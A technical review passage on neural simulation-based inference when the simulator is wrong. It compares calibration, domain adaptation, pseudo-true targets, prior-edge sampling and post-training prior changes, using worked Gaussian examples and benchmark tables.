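Text can help only as far as it predicts the simulator's error $\delta$. For a Gaussian model in which the posterior mean is $\alpha$ times the observation and each component of $\delta$ has variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, Arunkumar and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the posterior mean's squared error by at most $2\alpha^2\sigma_\delta^2\,I(\delta; z)$, where $I$ is the mutual information in nats. When the text is only weakly informative, the correction can make the posterior worse, and on one problem it widened the gap between the ordinary posterior and the ideal one by 36%.

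The main tests used four sets of conditions, each with its own description and a fixed distortion. With 500 calibration examples, MA-SBI closed 91% to 101% of the gap between ordinary and ideal NPE on four problems. On an epidemic problem with late reports, it closed 87%, while a simplified RoPE with measured parameters closed more than 99%. A fuller version of RoPE did worse than ordinary NPE on one problem, but it had only 12 test observations to match, and RoPE was designed for larger batches.

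The method needs no parameter labels, but its standard training needs the simulator's output for the same inputs that produced each real observation. The benchmarks have this output because their "real" data are simulations with a distortion added. For real data, those inputs would include the unknown parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore used another version on 284 two-week periods of COVID-19 data from four countries. It averages each period's posterior over discrepancies from other periods with the same conditions. The average negative log-likelihood of its predictions fell from 6.93 to 3.16, but the team could not test whether the parameter estimates were more accurate because the true values were unknown.

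### When nobody can measure the parameters

Particle physicists can sometimes collect control data to correct their simulations. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses optimal transport to do this and reports that the method scales well to high-dimensional data in a realistic particle-physics example.

RoPE, FRISBI and flow-matching correction need a calibration set of real observations with known parameter values. Cosmologists can't collect one for $\sigma_8$, the parameter in the BOSS analysis, because there is only one universe to survey. Ruhlmann and colleagues allow calibration pairs from a more accurate simulator instead, but this corrects only the difference between the two simulators, so any error in the more accurate one remains.

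Methods for unlabelled data have limits in cosmology too. Thousands of gravitational lenses could provide a sample for domain adaptation, but a survey reduced to one summary vector can't show how real summaries vary. Robust summary learning can work with one observation. Self-consistency training needs only a few, but it requires a reliable likelihood. Wehenkel and colleagues argue that validating inference with any of these methods requires a labelled test set. For parameters like $\sigma_8$, those labels can come only from simulated universes.

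## Which posterior is the right answer when the simulator is wrong

Wehenkel and colleagues want labelled test data because they judge a posterior by whether it contains the true physical value. Mishra and colleagues instead compare their posterior with the exact one, which requires a likelihood but no true values. Other researchers aim for a pseudo-true parameter, and some would rather give no answer when the data look unfamiliar. The first three aims coincide if the simulator is correct and the network is accurate, but a method can meet one standard and fail another when the simulator is wrong.

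### The exact posterior can be overconfident

In the Gaussian toy problem, the assumed model fixes the spread of the data at 1, so the exact posterior has a width of 0.1 whatever the real spread is. With added noise of scale $\sigma$, the mean of 100 observations actually scatters around the real mean by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}/10$. The exact posterior's 95% interval therefore contains the real mean with probability

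$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The calculation ignores the very weak prior.

| Noise scale | Width of exact posterior | Actual scatter of the estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 46% |
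| 4 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 37% |

A network that extrapolated perfectly would have the same coverage, so it would still be overconfident.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a general version of this result. For $n$ independent observations and a smooth model, the exact posterior approaches a Gaussian centered on the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, which in turn approaches the pseudo-true parameter. The posterior's covariance and the actual covariance of $\hat\theta$ are

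$$\frac{V^{-1}}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V^{-1} D\, V^{-1}}{n}.$$

Here $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, and $D$ is the covariance, under the real process, of the gradient of the log-likelihood. If the model is right, $D = V$ and the two covariances are equal. In the toy problem, $V = 1$ and $D = 1 + \sigma^2$. Both covariances shrink at the same rate, so more observations don't restore the coverage. The interval can also be too wide. If the real spread were 0.5, the 95% interval would contain the real mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Variational bagging* (2025) also concludes that ordinary credible sets generally lack valid coverage when the model is wrong.

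Cannon and colleagues mention bagging as a possible remedy. Bagging averages the posteriors from many bootstrap resamples of the data. An amortised network can produce these with little computation, though a simple version of bagging only makes sense for independent observations. At noise scale 2, bagging the exact posterior would widen it to about 0.245 and raise its coverage to 97%. If the simulator were correct, bagging would give a width of 0.14, when 0.10 would be enough. A network would still have to extrapolate, because nearly every resample also has a standard deviation far outside the simulated range.

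### Model error and network error

Model error is the exact posterior's failure to describe reality. Network error is the difference between the neural posterior and the exact one. One cause of network error is the extrapolation described earlier, which Frazier and colleagues call "extrapolation bias".

The table shows how these errors combine in the two heads built earlier for the toy problem. It assumes an observed standard deviation of 2.24, the typical value at noise scale 2.

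| Posterior | Width | KL divergence from exact posterior (nats) | Coverage of 95% intervals for the real mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0 | 62% |
| Head with log-width slope −1 | 0.029 | 40 | 11% |
| Head with log-width slope +1 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 97% |
| Right center, width equal to the actual scatter | 0.22 | 0.4 | 95% |

For the narrow head, model error lowers the coverage from 95% to 62%, and network error lowers it further to 11%. For the wide head, network error happens to compensate for model error. Correcting the wide head with importance sampling would bring it closer to the exact posterior but reduce its coverage of the real mean from 97% to 62%, so whether the correction is an improvement depends on which of the two is the goal.

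The remedies from earlier sections address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Effect on network error | Effect on model error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warns where it is likely | Warns if the fault shows in the summaries |
| Ensembles and cautious training | May cover it with extra width | May cover it by chance |
| Self-consistency, importance sampling, MCMC | Can remove it if the likelihood is computable | None |
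| Error models | Reduce it by moving the observation towards the simulations | Reduce it if the assumed error is realistic |
| Robust losses | Reduce the part caused by outliers | Reduce the part caused by outliers |
| Robust summaries and domain adaptation | Reduce it by making real and simulated summaries alike | Reduce it if they preserve the parameter's meaning |
| Calibration with measured parameters | Can correct it for similar observations | Can correct it for similar observations |

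### Pseudo-true values depend on the distance

ABC has the most developed theory for wrong simulators. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, proved that the ABC posterior concentrates on its pseudo-true value if the tolerance decreases slowly enough to the smallest achievable distance. The choice of distance affects this value only when the model is wrong.

In one example, two summaries both settle at $\theta$ in the simulator but at $b$ and $-b$ in reality. Under Euclidean distance, the closest match is $\theta = 0$. Changing the units of the first summary so that its differences are three times as large would move the closest match to $0.8\,b$.

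The width of the ABC posterior is no more reliable. If the tolerance shrinks too slowly, the posterior becomes uniform over a region whose size depends on the tolerance. Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the posterior does not converge to a Gaussian, and its credible sets can have any level of coverage.

The same paper analyses regression adjustment, which fits the relation between parameters and summaries in the accepted simulations and uses it to shift the accepted parameter values. If $\theta^*$ is the value that ordinary ABC finds, $b(\theta^*)$ its expected summaries, $b_0$ the real ones and $\beta_0$ the regression slope, the adjusted posterior concentrates on

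$$\tilde\theta = \theta^* - \beta_0^\top\big(b(\theta^*) - b_0\big).$$

This value need not minimise any sensible distance and can even lie outside the allowed parameter range. Nonlinear adjustments have the same problem. NPE also fits a relation on simulations and then evaluates it at summaries the simulator can't reach. The theorem doesn't cover NPE, but it gives little reason to expect NPE's posterior to concentrate at ABC's pseudo-true value.

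A pseudo-true value can also differ from the physical one when the model fits perfectly, as in the earlier example of a simulator that adds a constant offset to a sensor's readings. Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that such a model is well specified under the standard definition. With noise of standard deviation 1, an offset of 0.5 and a nearly flat prior, a 95% interval would contain the true value about 65% of the time with 10 observations, and 0.1% of the time with 100.

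### What published tests measure

Evaluations of these methods use four different standards.

| Standard | Examples | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Cannon and colleagues; Mishra and colleagues; the reaction-time test | A way to compute the exact posterior |
| Pseudo-true value | The time-series example of Kelly and colleagues | A chosen distance |
| True parameter | O'Callaghan and colleagues; the wind and light tunnels | Distorted simulations or independent measurements |
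| Predictive fit | The toad, radio and mouse tumor data | Observations and simulations |

Predictive fit is the easiest to measure on real data, but it can't reveal an offset like the one above. O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that unsupervised domain adaptation can improve predictions by changing what the parameter means.

The choice of standard can reverse a verdict. In the time-series example of Kelly and colleagues, ABC succeeds because it concentrates near $\theta = 0$, the pseudo-true value. The exact posterior is very different. The observed series is so close to flat that the exponential term in the Gaussian likelihood is nearly 1 for almost every $\theta$. What remains is the normalising constant, which depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta$:

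$$p(x \mid \theta) \propto |\Sigma_\theta|^{-1/2} \approx \sqrt{1-\theta^2}.$$

With the uniform prior from −1 to 1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, barely narrower than the prior's interval of −0.95 to 0.95. This also holds if the posterior conditions on the two summaries. A tight ABC posterior around zero would therefore be overconfident relative to the exact posterior. NLE's posterior concentrated at the edge of the range, so it fails by both standards.

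The ranking of methods also depends on the metric in the contaminated-data test by Bharti and colleagues. NLE with adjustment parameters had the lowest squared error, but its 95% regions never contained the true values. Weighted score matching with a flow had the best coverage and came closest to the clean-data posterior.

In their review, Kelly and colleagues call for standard metrics and benchmarks for wrong models, like those that already exist for correct ones.

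### The case for each answer

The exact posterior depends only on the simulator, the prior and the data, so two groups that share all three should get the same answer unless one has made a computational error. If the model is correct, Bayesian updating is also the optimal basis for decisions. Critics reply that this guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong, as the 62% coverage illustrates. The exact posterior also may not exist. In the Weibull test described earlier, the simulator can't produce the negative minimum in the contaminated data, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, but a network still returns a posterior. Cannon and colleagues leave open whether the exact posterior is a desirable target when the model is wrong.

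Supporters of pseudo-true parameters want a target that data can identify even when every parameter value is wrong. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, define this target as the parameter value that minimises a chosen discrepancy, such as the Hellinger distance, between the model and the real distribution. Their confidence sets for it remain valid when the model is wrong. The usual simulation-based method forms a confidence set from every parameter value that a test fails to reject, but when the model is wrong, the tested hypothesis is false for every value. In the toy problem at noise scale 2, a test sensitive to the standard deviation would reject every value and leave an empty set. Tomaselli and colleagues avoid this by testing how well each value fits relative to others. Their paper covers only independent observations.

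The strongest reply comes from an economics paper, *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, in which Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian who cares about the true parameter should believe that it is near the pseudo-true one. They study a linear problem with unlimited data and a natural class of priors over the model's error. Within this class, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior implies that the error is negligible and, after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong, that the error is still as small as possible. Small changes to the prior stop the posterior from concentrating there.

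They also construct intervals for the true parameter that are centered on the pseudo-true value and widen in proportion to the remaining misfit. These intervals have correct average coverage for any size of error, as long as the error is equally likely to point in any direction once the summaries are suitably scaled.

The toy problem shows how much this protection can widen the interval. At noise scale 2, ignoring sampling noise, the standard deviation exceeds 1 by 1.24, which is the misfit. For one parameter and two equally weighted summaries, the symmetry condition gives a 95% interval that extends 12.7 times the misfit on each side, or about 15.7. An interval of 0.44 on each side would be enough, because the noise hardly affects the mean. More summaries per parameter would lower the multiplier.

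If we assume an upper limit on the error, the range of possible parameter values narrows as the model gets worse, which Andrews and colleagues call counterintuitive. When the total error in the two summaries is at most 1.5, the range extends 1.44 on each side of the observed mean at noise scale 1, but only 0.85 at noise scale 2, because the larger misfit uses up more of the allowed error.

A doctor who needs a patient's cardiac output can only use a posterior calibrated for the real quantity. Unlabelled data can't supply one without an assumption about the error. O'Callaghan and colleagues assume that the unmodelled corruption doesn't change what the parameter means. This is reasonable for a noisy sensor, but a parameter may have no real counterpart. The moving-average parameter in the time-series example describes a mechanism that the real process lacks, so no experiment could measure its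 true value.

Withholding the posterior avoids a false claim. Andrews and colleagues point out that if the error can be anything, every parameter value is compatible with every data set, so the data provide no information about the true value. But in practice, refusing to answer can discard useful information. At noise scale 2, the observed mean still locates the real mean to within about 0.22, compared with a prior width of 5.

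### An experiment to separate these views

A useful experiment would need a physical apparatus whose settings the experimenter controls, like the light tunnel, and a simulator of it with a computable likelihood. The experimenter would introduce faults of increasing size, collect many data sets for each, and run both an exact sampler and the neural methods on them. To separate network error from model error, the experimenter would score each posterior against the exact posterior, the pseudo-true values and the real settings.

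It would be most informative to compare the exact posterior's coverage with the power of a predictive check. In the toy problem, a 5% test on the standard deviation would reject the model half the time at a noise scale of about 0.55, where the exact posterior's 95% intervals still have 91% coverage. Recovering the exact posterior and then checking the model would work well for such faults. With the constant offset, however, coverage collapses and a predictive check does not detect the error.

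If most realistic simulator faults resembled the extra noise, the case for the exact posterior would be strong. If many resembled the offset, users would need measured parameters or outside knowledge of the error. A pseudo-true target would gain support if a distance chosen in advance repeatedly gave values near the real settings, and cautious training would if its posteriors widened as the actual error grew.

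## Whether unfamiliar data signal an unusual parameter or a faulty simulator

Epidemic case counts can look unlike any training simulation because the disease spreads faster than the prior allows for, or because the reporting is faulty. The estimate should move away from the prior to fit the data if the infection rate is unusual, but give the data less weight if the reports are faulty. Most corrections are based on one of these explanations, and which one is right often can't be determined from a single observation.

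### One reading with two explanations

Suppose a parameter $\theta$ has a standard normal prior, and an instrument measures it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Simulated readings then have a standard deviation of 1.12, so a reading of 5 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from their mean. The table compares the assumed model with one that has a wider prior and one that has a noisier instrument.

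| Model | Prior standard deviation | Noise standard deviation | Density of the reading | Posterior mean | Posterior width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.000016 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Wider prior | 4.97 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 4.95 | 0.50 |
| Noisier instrument | 1 | 4.90 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Widening the prior raises the estimate from 4.0 to 4.95, while adding noise lowers it to 0.20. Both alternatives predict readings with variance 25, so the reading of 5 has the same density under each and doesn't change the odds between them. If a scientist considered them equally likely beforehand, the combined posterior would have one peak near 5 and another near 0.

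If each reading comes from a different object, collecting more unlabelled readings doesn't help distinguish the two alternatives, because both predict the same distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, 25)$, for the whole collection.

A method that recovers the exact posterior, such as the self-consistency training of Mishra and colleagues, gives the data full weight, which is what a user wants if the parameter is unusual. Error models and robust losses give the data less weight. In the earlier example with measurements of 0.5 and 3.0, this led robust NPE to discount the correct value.

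### Aligned summaries under four kinds of mismatch

Domain adaptation makes real and simulated summaries look alike, so it also discounts whatever distinguishes the real data. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz et al., 2025) tested it with wrong priors and with faulty simulators, comparing ordinary NPE, NPE trained on noisy simulations, and two forms of alignment, one based on the MMD and one adversarial.

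Their first benchmark task was to infer the two means of a Gaussian from 100 points. They shifted or widened the distribution of the true means, increased the spread of the points, or replaced some points with fixed values of ±1.5. Each network trained on 49,920 simulated data sets, and the aligned networks also trained on an equal number of unlabelled observed data sets.

When the prior was wrong, every network did poorly compared with the exact posterior, and the aligned ones had especially large errors and poor calibration. When some points were replaced, both aligned networks, measured against the true means, beat ordinary NPE and even the exact posterior, which treats the replaced points as genuine. For example, if the true mean is 1 and a fifth of the points are replaced, the average falls to about 0.8, two posterior widths too low.

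When the points were more spread out, MMD alignment slightly reduced the error but gave poor calibration. Adversarial alignment failed to match the summaries and performed badly, although the same network did well on simulated data.

The second benchmark was to reconstruct a 256-pixel image of a handwritten digit from a blurred, noisy version. The networks trained on 50,000 images from the MNIST collection. The aligned networks also used the 1,000 unlabelled test images in training. Elsemüller and colleagues created four mismatches:

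- They took the test digits from another collection, USPS, whose digits have smaller margins. This makes the prior wrong but leaves the camera model correct.
- They increased the blur by 25%.
- They set 10% of the pixels to black or white at random.
- They set two of the 16 rows to black.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of the posterior draws, divided by the range of the true values. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the alignment.

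| Method | $\lambda$ | Wrong prior | More blur | Random pixels | Black rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPE | – | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| NPE trained on noisy simulations | – | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Adversarial alignment | 0.01 | 0.342 | 0.109 | 0.231 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial alignment | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| Adversarial alignment | 1 | 0.373 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.223 |
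| MMD alignment | 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| MMD alignment | 0.1 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| MMD alignment | 1 | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

When the prior was wrong, all the robust methods did worse than ordinary NPE. Adversarial alignment reduced the error for all three camera faults at every penalty weight. Training on noisy simulations worked best for random pixels, which resemble the noise added to the simulations.

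With $\lambda = 1$, MMD alignment removed all the information from the summaries, and the error was about 0.32 for each camera fault. Ordinary NPE had almost the same error with random pixels and black rows, so it did no better there than a network that ignored the image. These errors include both the offset and the spread of the posterior, so they don't show whether the posteriors were overconfident.

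Elsemüller's doctoral thesis, *AI for Cognitive Science* (2025), extends the study to a population model with contaminated data and a large real data set on human decisions. It reaches the same conclusion, that alignment helps when the simulator is wrong and does harm when the prior is wrong. The thesis also describes the choice of $\lambda$ as an open problem, since users don't know the true parameters of their real data.

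### Why alignment needs the right prior

Alignment imposes a condition that real data meet only if their parameters follow the prior. If a network is accurate on simulations, its posteriors average to the prior over all simulated data sets. Perfect alignment gives the real summaries $h(y)$ the same distribution as the simulated summaries $h(x)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*(y)}\big[q(\theta \mid h(y))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[q(\theta \mid h(x))\big] = p(\theta).$$

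The posteriors for the real data must therefore also average to the training prior, whatever the real parameters are. If the real parameters average 3 and the prior mean is 0, the estimates will be 3 too low on average. In the image benchmark, perfectly aligned summaries would make the reconstructed USPS digits look like MNIST digits on average, with overly wide margins.

If the prior is right and only the simulator is faulty, correct posteriors would also average to the prior, so imposing the condition does no harm. But it doesn't ensure that each observation gets the right posterior, as the earlier example of the reversed correction showed.

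Elsemüller and colleagues give a related explanation, that alignment in effect replaces the observation with adjusted data that fit the assumed model better. When the true parameter is unlikely under the prior, the part of the data that conflicts with the model is the evidence against the prior, so discarding it leaves less information to correct the estimate. Huang and colleagues reported that MMD alignment was robust to a shift in the prior mean, but they tested only one observation, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result.

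They recommend two checks on an aligned network, both relative to ordinary NPE. The first is whether the real and simulated summaries are closer together, and the second is whether simulations from the posterior match the observations better. With the wrong prior in the image benchmark, most aligned networks would pass the first check, since the MMD between the summaries fell from 0.249 to between 0.013 and 0.026 at the two lower penalty weights. These networks would fail the second, because the error of the simulated observations rose from 0.081 to at least 0.134.

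The second check works less well when a fault resembles a change in the parameter. In the one-reading example, simulations from the assumed model match the reading of 5 only if $\theta$ is near 5, so the check would favor following the data even if the instrument were faulty.

### A pretrained network

Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, also compared the two kinds of mismatch. They used TabPFN, a network pretrained on a huge variety of synthetic tables. The user gives it a table of simulated parameters and data along with the observation, and it predicts the parameters without further training. It handles one parameter at a time, each conditional on the previous ones:

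$$q(\theta \mid x) = \prod_j q(\theta_j \mid \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{j-1}, x, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the table of simulations.

They tested this method and ordinary NPE on the two-dimensional Gaussian problem with 100 simulations. In one set of tests they changed the mean and variance of the prior, and in the other they changed the variance of the points and mixed in noise from a skewed distribution. They then measured how well a classifier could distinguish the resulting posteriors from the exact posterior under the correct model.

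Both TabPFN and ordinary NPE got worse as the mismatch grew, and a wrong prior did more harm than a wrong likelihood. TabPFN stayed closer to the correct posterior over a wider range of mismatches. This may partly reflect its general accuracy, because it also did much better than ordinary NPE on most correctly specified problems with only 100 simulations. The finding about the prior depends on the ranges tested, since the two kinds of fault have no common scale. The reference posterior used the correct model, so the scores combine model error with network error.

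### Simulating beyond the edges of the prior

The direct remedy for unusual parameters is to simulate them. But large simulation projects in astronomy often draw parameters uniformly from a box and release the results for others to use, so an analyst whose posterior reaches the edge of the box has no simulations beyond it.

Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Learning at the Edge*, add Gaussian tails to the uniform distribution. For one parameter with limits $a$ and $b$, the training density is

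$$\tilde{p}(\theta) = \frac{1}{b-a+\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \begin{cases} \exp\{-(\theta-a)^2/2\sigma^2\}, & \theta < a \\ 1, & a \le \theta \le b \\ \exp\{-(\theta-b)^2/2\sigma^2\}, & \theta > b. \end{cases}$$

They call this Tailed-Uniform sampling and recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 40% of the box's width. A factor of $p(\theta)/\tilde{p}(\theta)$ then restores the prior the analyst wants.

They first tested sampling with tails on a two-parameter Gaussian problem with 6,000 simulations per method, again using a classifier to compare the posteriors with the exact ones. A score of 0.5 is ideal, and they treat lower scores as worse. With uniform sampling, the score fell below 0.35 near the edges of the box. With tails, it stayed between about 0.44 and 0.49 across the whole box, although uniform sampling did slightly better near the center. Near the edges, a network trained on 2,000 simulations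 with tails beat one trained on 16,000 uniform simulations.

Tirapongprasert and Ho attribute the problem to the sudden drop in density at the edge, which is hard for neural networks to learn. In the Gaussian test, the cause may be simpler. The prior used for the exact posterior extends beyond the box, and the network can't learn what happens outside it from more simulations inside it.

They also inferred two cosmological parameters, the matter density and the Hubble parameter, from how strongly matter clusters at 64 scales. The data constrain one combination of these parameters much better than the other, so the posterior is long and thin and easily reaches the edge of the box. In the long direction, the score for uniform sampling fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 at both ends, while the score for sampling with tails showed no such drop. In the short direction, the two methods did about equally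 well.

When there are many parameters, a large share of the simulations fall in the tails. If the tail width $\sigma$ is 10% of the box's width, 36% of simulations fall outside the box with two parameters and 97% with 16. Tailed-Uniform sampling still did better near the edges in tests with up to 16 parameters, but hardly any of its simulations lie more than three tail widths beyond an edge.

Training on a wider prior can also hide a fault. In the one-reading example, a network trained with a prior standard deviation of 4.97 would have many readings near 5 in its training data. It could return the exact posterior for either prior, but a detector based on that data would no longer flag readings near 5. If the instrument is faulty, the user gets a confident wrong answer without a warning. Also comparing the reading with simulations from the original prior would preserve the warning.

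### Changing the prior after training

A scientist who decides that the prior was wrong may not want to retrain the network. Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, change the prior of a trained diffusion model. This type of network generates posterior draws by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step the network computes the score $s_p(z, \tau, x)$, the gradient of the log density of the noisy parameters $z$ when the noise has variance $\tau$.

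Changing the prior multiplies the posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider ratios proportional to

$$\exp\big(a^\top\theta - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2\big).$$

Multiplying Gaussian noise by such a factor gives another Gaussian with a different center and variance. The score under the new prior is therefore

$$s_q(z, \tau, x) = \frac{a - \kappa z}{1+\kappa\tau} + \frac{1}{1+\kappa\tau}\; s_p\!\left(\frac{z+\tau a}{1+\kappa\tau},\; \frac{\tau}{1+\kappa\tau},\; x\right).$$

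This is exact if the original score is exact, and each step still needs only one network evaluation. Sums of these factors allow more complicated changes to the prior.

The table shows how well a classifier could tell the draws apart from those of the correct posterior after the prior became five times narrower. A value of 0.5 is ideal and 1 is the worst. Reweighting resamples the original draws using the ratio of the priors. PriorGuide is an earlier method that approximates the new score.

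| Problem | Old prior | Reweighting | PriorGuide | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons | 0.691 | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.532 |
| Simple likelihood, complex posterior | 0.917 | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.608 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | 0.742 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Gaussian, 10 parameters | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| Gaussian, 20 parameters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| Combining sensory cues | 0.948 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.551 |

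Spectra matched or beat PriorGuide on every problem and generated draws 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the timing tests.

These tests made the prior narrower, whereas an unusually large parameter requires a wider one. The new prior can't include values that the training prior excludes, and widening a Gaussian prior makes $\kappa$ negative. In the one-reading example, widening the standard deviation from 1 to 4.97 gives $\kappa = -0.96$, and the formula then works only for noise variances below 1.04. Diffusion models normally start with much more noise than that. The original network's training data would also have included almost no readings near 5.

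Training with the wide prior and narrowing it later avoids both problems. The user could then see the estimate move from 4.95 to 4.0 as the prior narrows. Spectra doesn't determine which prior is right, and it leaves the simulator unchanged, so this comparison can't reveal a faulty instrument.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

A summary whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter can reveal a faulty simulator whatever the prior is. In the Gaussian toy problem, the standard deviation $s$ is such a summary, so a value of 2.24 is equally improbable under every prior and suggests a fault in the simulator. A mean of 30 with an ordinary $s$ would be 6 prior standard deviations from the center, which could be due to an unusual parameter or a constant offset. An MMD alarm computed from both summaries would not show which one was unusual, so it helps to test $s$ separately.

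Few simulators have a summary that is independent of the parameters, so the user can simulate far beyond the prior and check whether any parameter value reproduces the observation. In the time-series example of Kelly and colleagues, no value reproduces the observed near-zero variance, so the simulator must be wrong. If some value does match, either an unusual parameter or a faulty simulator remains possible.

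Several observations can help distinguish an unusual parameter from a faulty simulator when the two explanations predict different patterns. Suppose researchers assign objects at random to two instruments, and only one gives widely scattered readings. That instrument is probably faulty, because random assignment gives both groups the same distribution of parameters. If both instruments give widely scattered readings, the prior may be too narrow or the instruments may share a fault. Zhao and colleagues note that gravitational-wave astronomers can use a population of events to choose the prior for each event, but this relies on the simulator being right.

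Repeated measurements of one object can separate an unusual parameter from random noise. If a second reading in the one-reading example is 4.6, the odds favor the wider prior over the noisier instrument by about 9 to 1, assuming they started even. A third reading of 5.2 raises them to about 95 to 1. These odds assume independent errors. An offset that is the same in every reading of an object would also produce consistent readings.

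Measuring objects with known parameters can reveal such an offset and also provide strong evidence about noise. If an object known to have $\theta = 0$ gives a reading of 3, the odds favor the noisier instrument by more than five million to one, while a reading of 0.3 favors the accurate instrument by about 8 to 1. A calibration set like the one Senouf and colleagues use could therefore first show whether the simulator needs correcting. The known values should include some near the disputed one, because an instrument can be accurate near 0 and wrong near 5.
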